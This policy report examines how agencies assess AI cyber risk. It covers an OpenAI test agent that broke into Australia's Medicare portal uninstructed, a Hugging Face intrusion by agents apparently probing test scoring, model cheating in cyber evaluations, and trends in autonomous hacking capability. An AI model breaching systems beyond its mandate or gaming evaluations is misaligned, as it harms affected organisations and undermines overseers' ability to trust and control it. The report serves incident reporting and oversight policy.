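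RAND examined six dangers: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It found that the risk from asteroids and volcanoes was staying about the same, while the four risks influenced by human activity were growing or could grow over the coming decade. AI could make several of the others worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. Geologists can use traces of past eruptions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, but AI has no comparable record, so comparing its risk with the others depends almost entirely on judgement.

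The law requires a new report only every ten years, which is often enough for volcanoes but not for AI. RAND finished its study before Mythos, before the NSA had its benchmark and before anyone had seen AI agents break into a company on their own initiative. FEMA could keep the study useful without repeating all of it by asking CAISI and the Energy Department once a year whether anything in the AI chapter is now wrong, then telling the states what to change in their own plans.

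## Australia and the question of who assesses an AI agent with no attacker behind it

On 24 September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website without being told to. The website provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. The agent opened both public and non-public files, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that this may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

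### From the breach to the announcement

OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, which it had asked to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament in November, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then got round the restrictions on the Medicare portal, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

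Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said that the agent's contacts with three other public bodies, including the health institute, appeared entirely normal. Marles spoke on the day of the announcement, when investigators had only just started. Documents released later suggest that the contact with the institute was not normal, because the agent tried to obtain non-public data. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

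| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach (roughly) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old tests | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
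| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 93 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 98 |

Albanese complained most about the 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email, a figure given in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI didn't know about the breach either for the first 54 days, but it then knew for 30 days without telling the government.

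Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that he thought staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact technical people. Staff emailed a mailbox meant for the public to report security flaws, and Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later.

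### What each agency is there to assess

Australia has agencies that deal with hostile actors, weak computer systems, disasters and AI models. Whether each would assess an accident like this one depends on what it looks for.

| Agency | What it assesses | Does an agent's unintended breach fall within that? | Role in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Foreign intelligence, and the security of computer systems | Yes, as a breach of a system | Helped with the forensic investigation and the government's review |
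| Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) | Espionage, sabotage, foreign interference, political violence | Probably not, unless a hostile actor might be involved | Not named in the review |
| Office of National Intelligence (ONI) | International developments that matter to Australia | As part of a wider trend, but hardly as a single case | Not named in the review |
| National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) | Disasters and other crises, whatever their cause | Only if the consequences are serious | Not named in the review |
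| Australian AI Safety Institute | What AI models can do and the risks they create | Yes, as dangerous behaviour by a model | Learned of the breach after nine days, then helped with the review |

The last column relies on the *Terms of Reference* in which the prime minister's department (PM&C) named the bodies that would help with its rapid review. It was reasonable to leave out ASIO, since nobody suspected a foreign state. Leaving out NEMA is harder to understand, because the department also wanted the review to inform changes to crisis management. A hospital shut down by an agent's mistake would need much the same emergency response as one shut down by an attacker.

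ASD has the clearest role. Like Britain's GCHQ, it both collects foreign intelligence and helps others to protect their systems, and it can give that help whoever caused a breach. But some of its advice still assumed either an enemy or a careless user. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, guidance that ASD had issued by August, asked organisations to make one executive accountable for the risks from both malicious actors using AI and the organisation's own use of AI. The Medicare breach involved neither, because OpenAI wasn't malicious and Services Australia wasn't using the agent.

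By the day of Albanese's announcement, ASD had also published an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. Misalignment means AI behaviour that the system's developers or users did not intend. A month later, ASD's summary of its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* advised organisations to prepare for "malicious uses of AI by adversaries". Someone who read only that advice would again think mainly of enemies, although a short summary can't mention everything.

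The AI Safety Institute is the natural body to investigate why the model kept going after the portal had refused it. Services Australia's own records can't explain this because they show only what happened on its server. The institute would need the model or OpenAI's records of the test. It heard about the breach four days after ASD did, although AI behaviour is its speciality. The Australian Government (2026) had presented the institute in April as part of its effort to keep the law up to date with AI. That makes the late notification more awkward, though the four days probably made little difference to this investigation.

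Police have a similar problem with intent. Under Australian law, the basic offence of unauthorised access generally requires a person who meant to access the data and knew they weren't allowed to. That is hard to prove if an agent gets in without anyone directing it to. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law. But the federal police said only that they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether a crime occurred.

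### Between a threat and a hazard

Threat assessments depend on intent. Nobody intended the Medicare breach, so there was no threat to rate, however capable the agent was. Civil-protection planners look at consequences, and the breach had almost none. An unintended incident with minor consequences can therefore fall outside the scope of both threat assessors and civil-protection planners.

If a few facts had been different, assessing the incident would have been a particular agency's job. If a foreign intelligence service had sent the same agent to the same portal, ASIO and ASD would both have wanted to know why, even if the agent had taken only mundane statistics. If OpenAI's agent had accidentally stopped Medicare payments for a week, emergency planners would have had a crisis to study, even though nobody intended harm.

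The actual breach was still useful evidence for both groups. A hostile user with a similar model could presumably have broken into the same portal, and Kwon told the inquiry that others might deliberately do what OpenAI's agent had done by accident. The breach also revealed a type of accident that could do much more damage in a control system. An agency that records only hostile acts or serious damage will miss that evidence.

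Part of the case fits a vulnerability assessment. In May 2026 the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warned government bodies that advanced AI increased the risks from known flaws and outdated systems. The Medicare portal was an outdated system, and the responsible minister has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected website. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* interpreted the warning to mean that AI worsens existing weaknesses rather than posing a new kind of risk. That explains well why the portal was easy to enter, but not why an agent doing research tried to break in or how often other agents will do the same.

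*Cyber Security Legislative Package*, an advocacy submission on Australia's cyber-security laws, asked the government to make an "all-hazards" national risk assessment that considers future risks from AI. It also asked for the official explanation of the new laws to mention "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires. This would help planners include severe accidents without having to identify an enemy. But a national assessment normally ranks large emergencies, and a breach of a statistics website wouldn't qualify, so someone would still have to collect the small incidents separately and look for a pattern.

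### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because of a bigger one at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their cyber skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to harm the company.

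During those four days, it would have been reasonable to suspect a criminal gang or a hostile state. A case like this belongs to both kinds of assessor, at least until investigators know who was responsible. If each waits for the other to decide what kind of event it is, they lose the days when evidence is easiest to collect. MI5's interest in risks from AI itself makes sense for the same reason.

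The Medicare breach happened more than three weeks before the one at Hugging Face, but OpenAI discovered it only because it reviewed its earlier tests after the Hugging Face breach. Australia therefore knows about the Medicare breach partly because an American company noticed a different intrusion. Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, although the company told the Australian inquiry that it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

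### Counting incidents that only the developer can see

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Government bodies accounted for 31% of the cyber incidents reported to ASD in 2022–23, according to the Australian National Audit Office. But they can report only what they notice, and Services Australia had not noticed the breach for almost three months.

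*Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reported that ASD recorded more than 1,500 incidents in the year to June 2026, 20% more than the year before. The breach happened in the last two weeks of that period, but ASD didn't hear about it until September. If ASD counts incidents when it responds to them, this one will appear in the following year's total. Anyone who used ASD's records in July to estimate how often AI agents had broken into federal websites could easily have concluded that it had never happened.

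The delay also affected what the agencies could tell others. On 22 June ASD and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in a joint statement on AI that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). An AI agent had broken into a government website four days earlier. ASD did not find out for another twelve weeks, so neither the June statement nor the August guidance could draw on the case.

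Better reporting will create a different problem, because the official count of incidents can rise when the danger hasn't. If agents cause 100 incidents a year, and developers report 10 of them in the first year and 60 in the second because they have started to look harder, the count rises sixfold. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents, and it is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Part of any rise in the number of incidents it reports over the next year will come from that review.

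To turn a count of incidents into a rate, an assessor also needs to know how many runs the agents made, and only the company has that number. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of test and training runs. If each of the 100 or so notices came from a single run, there was very roughly one incident per ten million runs or more. This estimate is unreliable because many runs can contribute to one incident, as at Hugging Face. At a constant rate, a company that doubles its runs will also double its incidents, without its models getting any worse.

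Anthropic's answer is hard to compare with OpenAI's for the same reason. Anthropic reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of an Australian government website. This is reassuring, but a transcript may not be equivalent to one of OpenAI's runs, and Anthropic's agents may have visited those websites less often. An outside assessor would need both companies to search in the same way and publish how much they searched.

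### What a duty to report would change

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, though the government did not release the review's findings. One recommendation was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including misaligned behaviour that isn't a cyber incident. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations don't themselves create a duty or set a start date. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such cases, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters.

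The effect of a reporting deadline will depend heavily on when it starts to run. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovering a breach, the government would still have heard about this one only after about 57 days, instead of 84, because OpenAI hadn't looked sooner. Monitoring might help more than a deadline. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during training and tests, and that this had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

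The review also asked officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, supports criminal liability because these companies are so rich that fines hardly affect them. But a company might search less carefully for old incidents if each one could become evidence against it.

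Another recommendation, meant to reduce that problem, is to explore protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. It is modelled on an existing rule that limits what the government may do with information that organisations give ASD about a cyber incident. Such protection would be most useful if it covered incidents that a company finds in its own old records, as OpenAI did. It should not cover a company that knew about a breach and kept quiet, because the government needs some way to punish that.

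The government plans to set up an AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties and evaluate models independently. It wants to put its AI bill to parliament in 2027. A regulator could require every developer to report in the same form, which would give ASD and the AI Safety Institute comparable figures. But reports about accidents would also have to reach ASIO while an attack was still a possible cause, and NEMA if an essential service might fail. In September, the one report that arrived took nine days to get from a public mailbox to the prime minister's office.

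## One trend in AI cyber capability set against the agencies' calendars

Assumptions about how much hacking an AI model can do without human help quickly become outdated. Britain's AISI has tried to measure how fast this ability is changing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and in May it reported that two newer models had exceeded both trends. Intelligence services, cyber-security agencies and civil-protection planners all need some view of this trend, but most of their main assessments come out once a year or less often.

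### What the doubling time measures

AISI uses a model's results on small cyber tasks to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI calculates a doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and says it is not a prediction.

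The February estimate covers models released since late 2024. There are only a few of them, but leaving out any single one still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, which is decent corroboration because METR uses different tasks. But both organisations use the same kind of measure on a similar selection of models, so a flaw in the method could affect both estimates.

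The two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, nearly reached the limit of what the suite can measure. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. When a model always passes a test, the result gives only a lower limit for its ability. AISI could therefore tell that the models had beaten the trend, but not whether they were part of a new, faster one.

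The doubling time also depends on how much computing AISI allows. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AISI had set a limit of 2.5 million per task. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in July, compares this limit with one of 50 million. At the higher limit, one recent model's task length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, as large a gain as a year of progress at the February rate. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the doubling time was 4.7 months at the lower limit, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. A state with a large budget and a criminal with a small one may therefore see different rates of progress.

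Some scores may also be too high. In the same month AISI reported finding cheating by models in all its cyber evaluations.

### From a 32-step attack to a hardened network

In "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated attacks, a model has to complete 32 steps to take full control of a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

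In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because a difference at least this large would turn up in more than a third of such comparisons even if both versions had the same chance of success. "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack aimed at industrial equipment, is better evidence. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the April version never did. The April failure is little evidence of how well that version could attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

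Both networks were undefended, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks.

AISI then built harder tests, including a simulated research company called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models started without login details and had to obtain a scrambled copy of an administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they designed experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AFP's report in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'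 UK cybersecurity test* (2026), gives a time of just over five hours, which is probably the fastest run.

This is stronger evidence than the spring results, but some conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and switched off one of Windows' protections, a wrongly configured router gave them an easier start than intended, and no security staff were watching. But the network also had none of the forgotten old equipment that attackers find in real companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the British NCSC, said it may be more secure than many live networks.

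AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). The result doesn't provide a new doubling time, because a test that an older model always fails and a newer one always passes shows progress but not its rate. AISI also wrote that it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow, but a test that models solve at the first attempt could hardly have provided such evidence.

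### Which reports could have used which estimate

AISI's February estimate was internal, so other governments could not look it up until it appeared in a post in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates the post to a Wednesday in the middle of that month, which would be the 13th. The public may have first seen the November estimate on 18 December 2025, when AISI announced its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers progress in cyber skills. The last column of the table assumes that date.

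| Date | What happened | Newest AISI doubling time open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| March and September 2024 | Ireland publishes its two latest national risk assessments | None |
| May 2025 | The British NCSC publishes its forecast to 2027 | None |
| 11 November 2025 | Estonia updates its two-year cyber forecast | None |
| 18 December 2025 | AISI announces its trends report | 8 months |
| 23 January 2026 | The Norwegian Intelligence Service stops editing *Focus 2026* | 8 months |
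| 6 February 2026 | Norway's three services publish their reports | 8 months |
| February 2026 | AISI makes its internal estimate of 4.7 months | 8 months |
| 18 March 2026 | The United States publishes its Annual Threat Assessment | 8 months |
| 13 May 2026 | AISI publishes the newer estimate | 4.7 months, with two models ahead of the trend |
| August 2026 | The period covered by the Dutch cyber-security assessment ends | As in May |
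| 24 September 2026 | Seven Dutch organisations issue their joint statement | As in May |
| 3 November 2026 | The British NCSC publishes its forecast to 2028 | As in May |
| 6 November 2026 | The Dutch coordinator NCTV publishes the cyber-security assessment | As in May |
| 1 December 2026 | AISI reports the Zero Energy result | As in May |

The Norwegian and American reports could have used only the slower estimate, unless AISI had privately shared the newer, faster one. The Dutch documents and the latest British forecast could have used the faster estimate. The British NCSC works closely with AISI and may have known about the faster estimate in February. Ireland's assessments are older than both estimates.

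An agency that could have used an estimate may not have needed it. Norway's Police Security Service (PST) wrote that AI would play a "key role" in cyber operations in 2026, and a different doubling time might not have changed that assessment. The doubling time would matter more to a ministry that has to estimate the probability of an attack two years from now.

### How far the two estimates diverge

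If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to AISI's two estimates. The last column uses the 16 minutes measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example starting point.

| Period | Growth, doubling every 8 months | Growth, doubling every 4.7 months | Ratio between them | What 16 minutes would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 2.1 | 45 minutes or 1.6 hours |
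| 2 years | 8 times | 34 times | 4.3 | 2.1 or 9 hours |
| 5 years | About 180 times | About 7,000 times | Nearly 40 | 48 or about 1,900 hours |

These figures show how much a projection depends on the doubling time and are not a forecast. The longest task in AISI's test suite takes an expert twelve hours, so AISI couldn't use it to confirm that a model can do 48 hours of work, let alone 1,900. A 7,000-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean a 7,000-fold increase in damage.

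The ratio between the two projections doubles about every 11 months. An annual report that uses the wrong growth rate can still be useful, but a five-year assessment can't. MI5 has teams that look five years ahead, Estonia allows four years between full risk analyses, and the Dutch national security strategy runs to 2029. These long-range assessments depend most on the growth rate, yet the bodies that produce them don't measure it. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimates of the doubling time ranged only from 4.1 to 5.0 months, but even that range becomes a sixfold difference over five years.

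A civil-protection planner may find a date more useful than a growth factor. Suppose an attack becomes practical once a model can reliably do 20-hour tasks. Reaching that length from 16 minutes takes 6.2 doublings, or about 50 months at the slower rate and 29 at the faster one. A water company that plans to replace its control systems over the next three years would finish in time at the slower rate but seven months late at the faster one.

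### Four possible failures

Several agencies that depend on the same fast-moving trend could go wrong in at least four ways. They could update too late, make conflicting assumptions, leave part of the danger unassigned, or count one piece of evidence as several. The evidence is better for some of these failures than for others.

Late updating is the best documented problem. The evidence in Norway's *Focus 2026* has to last about a year, during which capability would grow about threefold at the slower rate and sixfold at the faster one. The American assessment came out 20 days before Anthropic announced Mythos. AISI was also slow, taking about three months to get from its internal estimate to the public post. Germany's BSI raised its threat level in November and within weeks had new evidence to consider, the Zero Energy result.

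An agency can issue a warning between its regular reports, though. The British NCSC published its forecast to 2028 four weeks before AISI announced the Zero Energy result, then responded to the result at once with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Haigh told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours and to disconnect old systems that they can't monitor or update. He acknowledged that this advice was more urgent but not new. The record shows that some assessments fell behind the evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed as a result.

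There is less evidence of inconsistent assumptions. The American testing centre CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about eight months behind the best models. AISI put it five months behind on small cyber tasks. Both may be right, because CAISI's estimate covers several fields. But a hospital that used the eight-month figure to plan its cyber defences might think it had three months more than it did.

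Agencies also describe the cost of an attack differently. Germany's BSI saw computing costs as a barrier for criminals. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run on one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2, another downloadable Chinese model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A comparable run with Claude Opus cost about $85. Price is hardly a barrier for criminals who rent a model instead of running it on their own hardware.

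Ministries in the same country may also assume different growth rates, but they don't publish these assumptions. If one ministry used a doubling time of 8 months and another used 4.7 months for the same two-year scenario, their estimates of the attacker's capability would differ about fourfold. The Cabinet Office in London could see two different risk scores without knowing that the growth assumptions caused the difference.

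Accidents have already exposed gaps between mandates, as with Australia's Medicare breach. AISI has also disclosed an accident in its own tests, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It was reasonable for AISI to investigate why the Anthropic model Mythos 5 had pursued the attack, but it would be better if somebody outside the institute assessed such cases too.

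For deliberate attacks, the gap is mostly a lack of figures. To score the risk, planners need to know what share of attacks would cause a severe outage, and neither AISI nor the British NCSC publishes that share. No public case shows that its absence led to a bad decision.

Double counting is the hardest failure to observe because it happens when people read the warnings. In December, AISI and the NCSC each published a warning about the same test, and the NCSC had helped review the security design of the simulated network. Infosecurity Magazine's headline attributed the warning to "UK Security Agencies". Haigh cited AISI's test openly, so a careful reader can tell that there was only one experiment, but someone reading quickly might count the warnings as two independent findings.

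An invented example shows how this could distort a forecast. An analyst thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will carry out a serious attack on a defended network within two years. A new test result is three times as likely if the attack is coming as if it isn't, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, or 43%. If the analyst then counts a second agency's warning, based on the same result, as separate evidence of equal strength, the odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. On the British scale of probability terms, the forecast moves from "realistic possibility" to "likely" without any new evidence. Agencies are on record as relying on shared evidence in Britain, and probably did so in Norway, where two of them made nearly the same forecast about AI. But no public document shows an assessor counting such evidence twice.

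### The case against a single shared estimate

The agencies could reply that a better estimate of the growth rate would not help them much, because capability is only one part of the risk. AISI's task lengths do not show who intends harm or how widely companies will release a model.

The Zero Energy test had no security team, so, as Haigh pointed out, it provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable one. Defence would have to be tested separately, ideally with defenders who also use AI. But agencies with separate expertise don't each need to make their own guess at how fast models are improving, and most of them can't measure it.

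A better objection to a shared estimate is that every agency using it repeats its errors. METR (2026) described a mistake in its own statistical model, which it corrected on 3 March 2026. METR fits a curve to show how an AI model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and a term in the calculation had made these curves slightly too flat. This led METR to overestimate the task length at which the strongest models succeed 50% of the time. The correction cut recent estimates by up to 20%. If every agency in a country had adopted METR's figure, they would all have made the same error, and comparing their assessments would not have revealed it.

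At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 20% correction amounts to only about six weeks of progress. But the correction affected recent models more than older ones, so it also changed the apparent rate of growth. If the first estimate in a 15-month series is correct and the last needs cutting by 20%, extending the line between them for another five years will overstate growth over those years by a factor of about 2.4.

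Other uncertainties are larger. METR has only about 230 tasks, and the choice of tasks alone could often double or halve an estimate. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. One of the method's main developers had already written in a January post for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

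A shared estimate might also be unavailable when agencies need it. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may measure a new model late or skip it. Agencies that all waited for one laboratory's number could lose more time than agencies that made rough guesses. Agencies could reduce both problems by sharing a range, such as 4 to 8 months, and narrowing or widening it when a second laboratory's results came in.

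### From a capability estimate to a warning period

For most organisations, the lag between open-weight and closed models is a more practical measure than a doubling time. Open-weight models can be downloaded, and their developers can't monitor private copies or withdraw them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI found that the leading ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

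AISI got this figure by pairing each open model with the closed model it most resembled and comparing their release dates. On small tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the simulated networks, which require longer planning, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The shorter gap therefore applies to separate skills and the longer one to a whole attack, though AISI considers the network comparison weaker because it involves fewer tests.

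This lag gives defenders who have access to a closed model some months to find and repair their own weaknesses before a downloadable model has the same dangerous capabilities. During that time, the closed model's developer can restrict who uses those capabilities, at least in principle. If the lag held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, it would end between August and November 2026.

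Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provided an early check. The company released it on 16 July and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, just over three months after the Mythos announcement. Its average attempt reached step 17, though, close to Claude Opus 4.6's result in February. On 41 separate tasks that involved exploiting a known flaw, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so in about 20. Kimi K3 was therefore about three months behind if measured by a single success, five months behind if measured by its average attempt, and further behind in writing exploits.

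Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in these tests, and an attacker who can try many networks may need only one success. The three-month figure therefore matters to organisations with weak defences. For a better-defended company, the average is probably a more useful guide.

The same calculation works for Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra existed by 28 September, when AISI published a different test of it. Adding 4 to 7 months gives a date between late January and late April 2027. AISI didn't announce the Zero Energy result until 1 December, which left two to five months. That is enough time to install updates and disconnect neglected equipment, but not to replace a waterworks' control systems.

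Norway's next annual reports are due around February 2027 and the next American threat assessment around March, so much of this period could pass before they arrive. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the biggest recent jumps, so the period could also be longer. Organisations are still at risk in the meantime, because attackers can also misuse closed models, as they did in Monterrey.
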